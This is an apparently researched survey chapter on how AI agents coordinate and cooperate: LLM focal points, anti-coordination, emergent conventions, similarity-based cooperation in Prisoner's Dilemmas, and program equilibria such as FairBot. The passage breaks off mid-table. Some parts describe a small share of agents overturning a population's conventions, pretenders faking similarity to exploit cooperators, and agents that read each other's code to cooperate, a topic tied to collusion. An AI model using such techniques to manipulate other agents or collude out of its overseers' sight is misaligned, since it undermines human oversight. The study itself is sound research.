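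The models were much worse than people at choosing different answers. This should be easy, since two agents that each pick one of 100 cities at random would match only 1% of the time on average. In their written reasoning, the models usually recognized that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure answer. When asked for a geometric shape, the models answered "pentagon" a fifth of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the incentive and matched its own copy 93% of the time when it should have differed.

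The models knew enough answers to differ more often than they did. When the experimenters told them to list 100 answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Copies matched more often when the task merely rewarded them for differing.

A developer can make copies of a model less alike by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At the highest temperatures, copies matched less often under all three sets of instructions, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Pairing different models instead of copies had the same two effects, cutting unwanted matches by 19 percentage points and wanted ones by 20. Even at the extreme temperatures, people were still better than models at differing and worse at matching.

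Unwanted matches can harm the people the agents serve. The researchers give a made-up example of two firms that use AI agents to screen job applicants. Each agent can focus on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents focus on different sources, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If they focus on the same one, both firms make the same mistakes about the same applicants, and the figure falls to 69%.

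### When the focal point is cultural

Models trained on similar text share many associations, but not always the ones people share. The models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* coordinated well overall on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, but had trouble when the answer depended on local culture or everyday life. In one Nottingham question, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers.

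A prompt about culture largely fixed this. It described the model and its partner as both being from Nottingham and instructed the model to choose what the two of them would like. The models then chose Saturday night nearly every time. With this prompt, the seven models in the main analysis matched at least as often as people did across all the questions. Two other prompts made little difference overall. One recommended choosing an option entirely unlike the rest, and the other explained four features that make an option stand out.

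The culture prompt didn't help when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, whereas models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the prompt instead recommended the odd one out, the models chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and matched each other about as often as people did. But the models' focal point was still different from the human one, so a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida.

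As in the bargaining game, more reasoning didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered the rate of matching. This makes some sense, because longer reasoning can produce more arguments for different options without giving an agent new information about which one its partner finds convincing.

Some of the models' trouble with the Nottingham questions came from mixing model families. Without any special prompt, the three Llama models matched among themselves 2.5 times as often as random choice would have, compared with 2.2 times for people and 2.1 for the two Qwen models. The culture prompt may work partly by giving models from different families a shared written background. Every model received the prompt when it was tested, so the results don't show whether it helps an agent whose partner has different instructions.

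### The symmetry trap

Developers can use copies of one model if their agents will only ever need to match, or mix models if the agents will only need to differ, but many tasks require both. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the symmetry trap. Agents that behave alike, act at the same time and can't communicate will collide when they should split up, and anything that separates them will also separate them when they should stay together.

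If two identical agents choose independently among K targets, they pick different targets with probability at most 1 − 1/K. Suppose each agent picks target k with probability pₖ. They both pick target k with probability pₖ², so their chance of picking the same target is the sum of pₖ² over all K targets. This sum is smallest when every target is equally likely, in which case it is K × (1/K)² = 1/K.

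With eight targets, two agents have at most a 7/8 chance of choosing different ones. If they have to take all eight in four steps without a collision, they choose among eight targets, then six, then four, then two, so their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. A better model doesn't raise this limit as long as both agents have the same probabilities and choose independently. Choosing evenly among the eight targets gives them the best chance of separating, but only a 1/8 chance of choosing the same target when they need to.

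Identical agents have trouble avoiding collisions by predicting each other, because they reason the same way. Suppose each expects the other to take the red ball and therefore takes the blue one. Both end up taking blue. If each foresees this and switches to green, both take green. Yuan and colleagues found that agents predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time when the two had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones.

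The DivvyBench benchmark measures the effects by giving two agents ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. Some targets count only if exactly one agent selects them, and others only if both select them in the same step. The table shows how often pairs running Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B took all eight.

| Method | Agents must split up | Agents must meet | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
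| Reason about the task only | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Avoid replaceable conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Instructing agents to avoid replaceable conventions worked in Hayler and colleagues' signalling game. It does badly here because the agents need some division of the balls, and any division could be swapped for another that works equally well.

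### Dividing the work by role

Yuan and colleagues propose Theory of Scene, a set of instructions for reasoning about the shared situation instead of the partner's mind. Each agent knows its public role, such as leader or follower. It first checks whether the roles already divide up the work. Then it checks whether each target needs several agents at once, should go to just one agent, or has stages that agents should do in turn. It uses the answers to plan for the whole team, then does its own part.

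With eight balls to divide, for example, both agents might put the balls in the same order and assign the first four to the leader and the rest to the follower. If each ball needs both agents, they both start with the first one. Because they reason alike, they arrive at the same plan, and each does the part that matches its role.

Average success on DivvyBench rose from 71.1% for agents that predicted their partner to 99.6% for agents using Theory of Scene. In the GovSim simulation, five agents harvest a shared resource that regrows but collapses if they take too much. Total gain rose from 207 to 400 with Theory of Scene. The GovSim result is harder to interpret because each agent would like a bigger harvest for itself, and the instructions to divide up anything that one agent takes at the others' expense provide a rule for sharing as well as a way to coordinate.

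The method depends heavily on the role label. When Yuan and colleagues removed the label and set the temperature to zero, which takes away nearly all randomness, pairs that had to split up succeeded 0.7% of the time. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Pairs that had to meet succeeded every time with or without labels.

So a single public difference is enough, but someone has to supply it. A developer who runs the whole team can do this easily. Agents from different companies, however, might both arrive expecting to lead. They could use another difference, such as who arrived first or whose name comes earlier in the alphabet, if they agreed on which one to use. The instructions also tell agents to work through the targets in a standard order, so part of the agreement is in place before they start.

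However, the agents don't have to be identical. Theory of Scene succeeded at least 98% of the time when one partner ran on a different model. Differences in how agents reason can even help on their own. Pairs succeeded 65% of the time when both agents reasoned only about the task and 71% when both predicted their partner. When one agent used each method, pairs succeeded between 81% and 89% of the time, depending on which agent used which.

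### Conventions that emerge among agents

Agents that meet repeatedly can also develop their own convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and had random pairs try to choose the same one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their instructions didn't mention a group. Even so, groups settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested. This also happened with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

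Some letters won much more often than others, even among models that showed no preference for any letter in their first choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They traced its origin using Llama 3.1 and two letters, Q and M. An agent with no memories chose each letter about half the time. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a single mismatch it almost always switched.

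The bias appeared after two mismatches, so a developer who tested only the agents' first choices would have missed it. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose partner had played the other letter both times, chose M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, with the same mismatches, should have chosen Q just as often, but chose it only 45% of the time. This difference gave M a few more matches, each match made agents more likely to repeat M, and the group ended up choosing it.

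In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended this to pairs of words about people. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Interaction sometimes reversed the agents' preferences. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Outcomes also became more predictable as groups grew, with the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" instead of "White" rising from 63% to 100%.

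Conventions that work within each group may still clash when groups meet. In simulations by Flint and colleagues, groups running Qwen or Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings. Two companies' agents could clash like the two driving models that had learned to pull over to opposite sides. The simulations included only groups of identical agents, so it is unclear what a mixed group would settle on.

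A few stubborn agents can sometimes overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert the whole group. The share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group had started with. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. If conventions among deployed agents are as fragile as Llama 3's, someone who controls a small share of the agents could change what all of them do.

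Agents may even converge when they gain nothing from it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents are drawn to the most popular option, but this pull weakens as the group grows, until agreement becomes practically impossible. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes the published results for ten models. Agents saw everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000, the most the researchers tried.

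Flint and colleagues' groups nearly always agreed, whatever their size, probably because the agents were rewarded for matching and could remember what had worked. In both sets of experiments, though, all the options were equally good, so the results don't show whether a population playing Hi-Lo would settle on Hi, or could leave Lo once most members had chosen it.

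## Can agents cooperate because they expect to reason the same way?

Two copies of an AI agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma can each expect the other to make the same choice. This seems to give them a reason to cooperate, since each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. But each also gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these reasons should decide the choice, and AI agents, unlike people, may have to make that choice in practice.

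### Hofstadter's argument

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating in a 1983 column in Scientific American, and he called the idea superrationality. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) quotes his main premise: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." For the Prisoner's Dilemma, his argument goes roughly like this:

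1. The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and swapping the players changes nothing.
2. Both players reason perfectly, and each takes into account that the other does too.
3. If reasoning dictates an answer, both players will reach it.
4. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
6. So reasoning dictates cooperating.

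The second premise is partly circular. According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), Hofstadter defined superrational thinkers as those who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. Whether one player qualifies therefore depends partly on whether the others do.

A standard game theorist can accept everything up to step 5. On the standard analysis, there is one rational answer and both players reach it, but that answer is to defect. The dispute is about step 6, which compares only the two outcomes in which the players act alike, and whether a player may reason as if its own choice settled which of them will happen. Regan rejected a similar step for a different reason, that acting alike can be worse than acting differently. That objection doesn't apply here, because two cooperators get 6 in total, while a lone defector and its partner get 5.

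### Evidence and influence

Evidential decision theory allows agents to cooperate because they expect to reason the same way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the theory as choosing the action with the best "news value". The agent judges each option by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had chosen that option. Suppose its partner makes the same choice with probability b.

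| | Partner does the same | Partner does the opposite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3b |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4b |

Cooperating has the higher average when 3b is greater than 5 − 4b, which means when b is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The best argument for the evidential view is probably that its followers do well. Two copies that both follow it get 3 each, while two copies that both reject it get 1 each. Any well-informed spectator would also expect a higher score from an agent after learning that it had cooperated with its copy, and it seems odd for the agent to ignore information that spectators would use.

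Under causal decision theory, an agent should count only the effects of its choice. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. If the agent's choice has no effect on the partner, p is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore always better, by 1 + p.

The causal view is most convincing when an action is evidence of an outcome but doesn't influence it. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and a habit of waking up late. Waking up late is then evidence of a higher risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm wouldn't reduce that risk. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates because its choice is evidence that its copy will cooperate makes the same mistake as someone who sets an alarm to protect their heart. A causal theorist can accept that evidential copies score higher,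 and that it is better to be the kind of agent that cooperates, but still deny that cooperating is the better choice once the game has begun.

An evidential theorist can reply that someone who feels the urge to sleep in already has the evidence about their heart, so getting up tells them nothing more. Copies' choices, by contrast, are linked by the reasoning itself, and an agent doesn't know how that reasoning will end until it has finished. Functional decision theory, a newer view, goes further and treats the copies as running a single procedure. The agent then decides what that procedure should output, which for exact copies is to cooperate.

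Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the conflict between the evidential and causal theories to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The conflict is still unresolved, but a developer who builds both agents doesn't need to resolve it. The developer's decision about how the agents reason affects what both of them do, so even under the causal theory it makes sense to build them to cooperate with each other. The conflict matters when the agents have different owners or have to work out for themselves what to do.

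### Wanting everyone to change alike

The economist John Roemer reached a similar conclusion from Kant's moral rule that people should act only on principles they could want everybody to follow. Roemer calls a set of choices a Kantian equilibrium if nobody would want everyone to change in the same way. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, nobody would gain by changing alone.

The two tests give different results in the weakest-link game. If all 16 players choose effort 4, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each gets $1.00. This isn't a Kantian equilibrium, because each would get $1.10 if everyone moved up to 5. Only effort 7, where each player gets $1.30, passes Roemer's test. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also fails the test, because both players would do better if both cooperated.

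Istrate reports that critics have called this way of choosing "magical thinking", because the agent seems to act as if it could control what others do. Istrate answers that people do reason this way, whether or not they should. The moral version also doesn't require any false belief, since a Kantian can know that the others won't follow and still do what would be best if they did. That makes a Kantian easier to exploit than a superrational agent, which has a reason to cooperate only if it expects its partner to do the same.

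Both ideas work poorly when agents need to act differently. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, 20 people can each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if nobody else sends theirs. If everyone sends their name, or nobody does, nobody wins. The best common rule is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, but someone wins only 38% of the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best common rule without a shared signal is for each player to pick their own favourite half of the time. Each then gets 4.25 on average, less than either gets when both choose the same option.

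### How similar is similar enough?

Exact copies are rare. Two agents built on the same model will often have different instructions, and their developers may have connected them to different software. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that are only partly alike. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game follows the same strategy, and one agent considers switching to another. It assumes that each of the others has probability b of making the same switch and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, on that assumption, the agent can't expect to do better by switching. When b is 0, this is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the agent is checking whether it would be better off if everyone switched.

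In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each. If one agent switches to defecting, it gets 1 if the other also defects and 5 if the other cooperates. If the other defects with probability b, the switching agent gets 5 − 4b on average, which is no better than 3 when b is at least 1/2.

The agent could also switch to defecting with a small probability e, in which case it assumes that its partner will defect with probability be. Its expected gain from switching is (2 − 3b)e − be². When e is very small, the second term is negligible, so the agent gains by switching whenever b is below 2/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable against randomised switches only if b is at least 2/3.

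Defecting occasionally is more tempting than always defecting because each of the partner's defections usually does less harm. Defecting on a cooperator gains the agent 2 points in either case. If both agents always defect, the partner's defection lowers the agent's payoff from 5 to 1, a loss of 4. If both defect only occasionally, their defections rarely coincide, so the partner's defection usually lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 0, a loss of 3. At b = 0.6, an agent would lose 0.4 points by always defecting but gain 0.014 by defecting a tenth of the time. The only similarity equilibrium at that level is for both to cooperate 87.5% of the time, which gives them about 2.86 points each, slightly less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

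These thresholds are lower than 5/7 because they rest on a different assumption about what a partner does when it doesn't act like the agent.

| If the partner doesn't follow, it ... | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Cooperate if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 3b | 5 − 4b | 5/7 |
| cooperates anyway | 3 | 5 − 4b | 1/2 |
| defects anyway | 3b | 1 | 1/3 |

The evidential calculation above used the assumption in the top row. The test for mutual cooperation uses the middle row, because an agent that stays with the shared strategy has no reason to expect its partner to abandon that strategy. The bottom row applies to agents that start from mutual defection and consider cooperating. An agent that knows only that its partner is "60% similar" can't tell which row applies, and what it should do depends on the row.

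When b is close to 1, these differences matter less. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any similarity equilibrium, an agent gets at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less than it would under the best common strategy. Here R is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and n is the number of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 5, so two agents with b = 0.9 each lose at most half a point. With ten agents and the same b, the bound rises to 61% of R, so it guarantees very little.

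They also prove a stronger result for games in which even a small departure by everyone from the best common strategy lowers the payoff by a proportionate amount. If b is close enough to 1 in such a game, the best common strategy is the only similarity equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, and any b above 2/3 is enough for it. Some other games have no similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1.

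The same reasoning would determine which equilibrium to choose in Hi-Lo. If both agents choose Lo, they get 1 each, and an agent that switches to Hi expects 2b. When b is above 1/2, Lo is no longer an equilibrium, leaving only Hi. In the Stag Hunt, two hare hunters get 2 each, and an agent that switches to stag expects 4b, so hare is also no longer an equilibrium when b is above 1/2. Relying on similarity is less controversial in these games than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that chooses Hi or stag isn't giving up a sure gain.

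### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. With these payoffs, the threshold for mutual cooperation is 1/2 for both outright and randomised switches. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the model and its partner reason about the same strategic problem. Each model answered ten times at each of eleven scores.

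When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the much older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Similarity scores changed this for most models. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

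GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. Its written reasoning suggests why. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, assuming that a partner who didn't match would do the opposite. In an answer at 100%, perfect similarity seems to have led it back to the standard analysis, and it argued that both players would defect because both would see that defecting is always better.

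The models that cooperated mostly did so because they expected a higher payoff for themselves. Another model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The agent's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as scores rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Changing the payoffs had about the effect the theory predicts. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10 instead of 2, the theoretical threshold fell to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. Giving Gemini more time to reason made it switch more sharply from defection to cooperation at about 50%, so here reasoning did not simply lead to more defection.

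The prompt's wording affected cooperation more than it should have. When the prompt gave scores as differences, so that a 70% similar partner was "30% different", Haiku stopped cooperating altogether and Gemma cooperated only with a partner that was 0% different. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

Models also cooperated less with more players. In a public goods game with three players, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, Haiku never cooperated, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates, starting at 60% similarity. The theoretical threshold in this game is still 1/2. A contributor loses half a unit if neither partner contributes and breaks even if one does. Some models may have cooperated less because there was only a small chance that both partners would contribute, which is 25% if each contributes half of the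 time.

### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score gives an agent reason to cooperate only if it helps predict what the partner will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, career interests, decision-theory puzzles and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. The source made little difference to how the models responded. For two of the sources, the score only compared random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Gemini and Haiku responded to these scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized that these scores were meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the sequences matched perfectly. People can make a similar mistake, and have been more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

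The experimenters also computed real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models and let the pairs play. They measured similarity either by how often two models gave the same answers or by having each model judge the other's answers and reasoning. In the table, an average payoff of 1 would mean everyone defected, and an average of 2 would mean everyone cooperated.

| Source of the score | Same answers | Models' own judgement |
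|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models showed almost no cooperation when the exam score counted matching answers, because their answers often differed. Yet they still judged each other to be similar after reading those answers and the reasoning behind them. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* concludes that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models. Relying on that judgement is risky. For example, GPT-5.4 mini defects at every score, so an agent that cooperates with it because the two seem alike will get nothing.

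### Agents that work out the similarity themselves

Models might also cooperate with a copy because they favour their own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested this explanation in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using more than 200,000 decisions from seven models. When the partner's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Cooperation depended on whether the partner would decide the same way, as evidential reasoning would predict. This is good news for cooperation between agents from different companies.

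Agents may not need a score to tell how similar they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The agents inferred their similarity from past play, either with each other or against the same scripted opponents. In their theory, an agent is unsure how it will decide, so it predicts its own future actions as well as everyone else's. When it considers cooperating, it learns something about itself and therefore about any partner that has behaved like it so far. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting stable pattern an embedded equilibrium.

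Past play is better evidence than a score based on personality questions, but it makes it harder to tell why the agents cooperate. An agent that has seen its partner's record can predict the partner directly, without thinking about similarity. To rule this out, Kundu and colleagues showed their agents only a number.

There is some evidence that evidential reasoning becomes more common as models improve. The DTBench benchmark, as described by Epoch AI, has 407 questions that test whether a model understands problems of this kind and 130 that ask for its own view, such as whether to cooperate with a copy. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that understood these problems better also favoured evidential decision theory more. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same correlation in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

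This doesn't show that evidential reasoning is correct, since models may have picked up the view from particular texts or from how developers trained them. Answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what an agent does when its user's money is at stake. Training could also push models away from evidential reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one common learning method that produces behaviour closer to causal decision theory and several that produce evidential behaviour.

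### Verification, fakes and unequal positions

Even an accurate measurement of similarity can mislead. Suppose two unrelated agents each defect 95% of the time, at random. They will make the same choice in about 90% of games, well above every threshold in this section. But if one of them cooperates, the other still defects 95% of the time. An evidential agent needs to know how often partners cooperate when agents like itself cooperate, and how often they cooperate when agents like itself defect. Overall agreement on a set of test questions doesn't provide either number.

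Better tests could show whether two agents reason the same way, for example by having both play many versions of the game they are about to face. The tests wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose a partner is a true copy with probability q and otherwise a defector pretending to be one. Cooperating has an expected value of 3q and defecting has a value of 1, so an evidential agent should cooperate if q is above 1/3.

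But the pretenders earn more than the true copies. If a share q of a population are true copies that cooperate, they average 3q, while the pretenders average 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. If users switch to whichever agent earns more, the pretenders will spread until cooperating no longer makes sense. Similarity can therefore sustain cooperation only if it is hard to fake. A developer who runs all the agents on a platform can guarantee that the similarity is real, and agents that can read each other's code may be able to check it, but strangers who exchange scores can't.

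Hofstadter's argument assumes a symmetric game, so it is harder to apply when agents are in unequal positions. It isn't obvious, for example, what "the same choice" means for a buyer who decides whether to pay and a seller who decides whether to deliver. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) proposes an extension of superrational thinking to games without symmetry. Evidential reasoning doesn't strictly need symmetry either, since a buyer's decision to pay could be evidence that the seller will deliver. But the buyer would need data on how such decisions are correlated, which similarity to the seller wouldn't provide.

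Istrate suggests that agents could follow the same program even when it gives them different actions. In the Battle of the Sexes, both could follow the result of one shared coin toss, which would give each an average payoff of 8.5. However, Istrate doubts that any version of Kantian equilibrium is both fully general and practical.

Part of the difficulty is that agents can change alike in several ways. In one of Roemer's versions, everyone changes their action by the same amount, and in another, everyone changes it by the same proportion. Suppose one agent contributes 10 tokens to a common pool and another contributes 50. An equal increase of 5 tokens would raise the smaller contribution by half and the larger by a tenth. If both contributions instead rose by a tenth, the smaller contributor would add only 1 token. That agent might welcome the proportional increase but reject the equal one.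 Even agents that reason identically would have to agree on a version before they could ask whether everyone should change.

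## Can agents cooperate by inspecting each other's decision rules?

A similarity score is only indirect evidence of what a partner will do, and a partner can fake it. An agent that could read its partner's decision rule would have better evidence. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximizers do whatever benefits them most, so they defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, and otherwise defect. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because other constrained maximizers will then cooperate with you.

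This works only if people can tell constrained maximizers from straightforward ones. Suppose a population is half of each. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakenly cooperates with probability q. With the standard payoffs, constrained maximizers average 1 + p − q/2 and straightforward maximizers average 1 + 2q. Constrained maximizers therefore do better only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If dispositions were invisible, p and q would be equal, and constrained maximizers would do worse.

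Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Programs can be much easier to read. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote dispositions like Gauthier's as short programs that could examine each other, and had them play each other. He favoured a tougher rule than Gauthier's. An agent following Danielson's rule cooperates only when it must to get its partner's cooperation, so it takes advantage of partners that cooperate unconditionally.

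### Cooperating with identical code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in game theory. In a program game, each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code and then choose the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If neither cares about the other town's streets, each fund gets 40,000 units when both give to climate charities and 30,000 when both clean streets. But a fund that cleans streets while the other gives to climate charities gets 50,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

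The simplest solution is for both players to submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player then gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, because a player's choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

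However, two programs that follow this rule will defect against each other if their code differs at all. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an extra comment in one program is enough, as is writing one in C++ and the other in Python. The two funds' programs would probably differ, since each would contain code for its own fund's causes. A programmer could add a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to draw it up beforehand.

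### Cooperating when there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what its partner will do rather than how its partner's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No partner can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

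Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is hard to guess, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% predicted defection. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

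1. If B is provable, A is true, because the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate.
2. If A is provable, B is true, for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. The argument so far uses only the programs' code and elementary logic, so step 4 is itself provable.
6. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
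7. Both FairBots find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem concerns proof systems strong enough to prove statements about their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Even a reliable system can therefore prove this only about statements it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

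The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For the FairBots, let P be the sentence "if P is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose P is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can prove that P is provable. Together with P, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if P is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what P states. The argument has therefore proved P, and both programs do cooperate.

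The same reasoning resolves the circular expectations in Hi-Lo. Suppose each agent chooses Hi if it can prove that its partner will choose Hi, and otherwise chooses Lo. The same seven steps show that two such agents both choose Hi. In the Stag Hunt, agents with the corresponding rule hunt stag together, and neither risks hunting stag alone.

### Limited computing power and simulation

The original FairBot can't be run as a program because it would have to search infinitely many possible proofs. Critch solved this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, two of these bounded FairBots defect. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once k is large enough, even if their limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026)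 presents a proof of this result in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, using code written mostly by AI agents.

A blind search for a proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. But as Critch and colleagues point out, a program that tries the right proof first could finish in a fraction of a second.

Another approach is to run the partner's program and see what it does, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulate how its partner would act towards it and copy the result. At 1%, when two of these programs meet, each runs about 99 nested simulations on average before one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that simulated it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain until both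 original programs cooperate. Against this rule, a player who always defects gets 5 once in a hundred games and 1 in the others, an average of 1.04, whereas a cooperator gets 3.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. This is encouraging because different developers may not choose the same method for their agents.

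Simulation is harder with three players, because each program has two others to simulate. If each program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating.

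### Similar rules with opposite results

Critch and colleagues also studied a rule that seems friendlier than FairBot's. A program with this rule cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. But two such programs defect against each other, because the argument from Löb's theorem works just as well for defection. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

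| Rule | With a copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With an unconditional defector |
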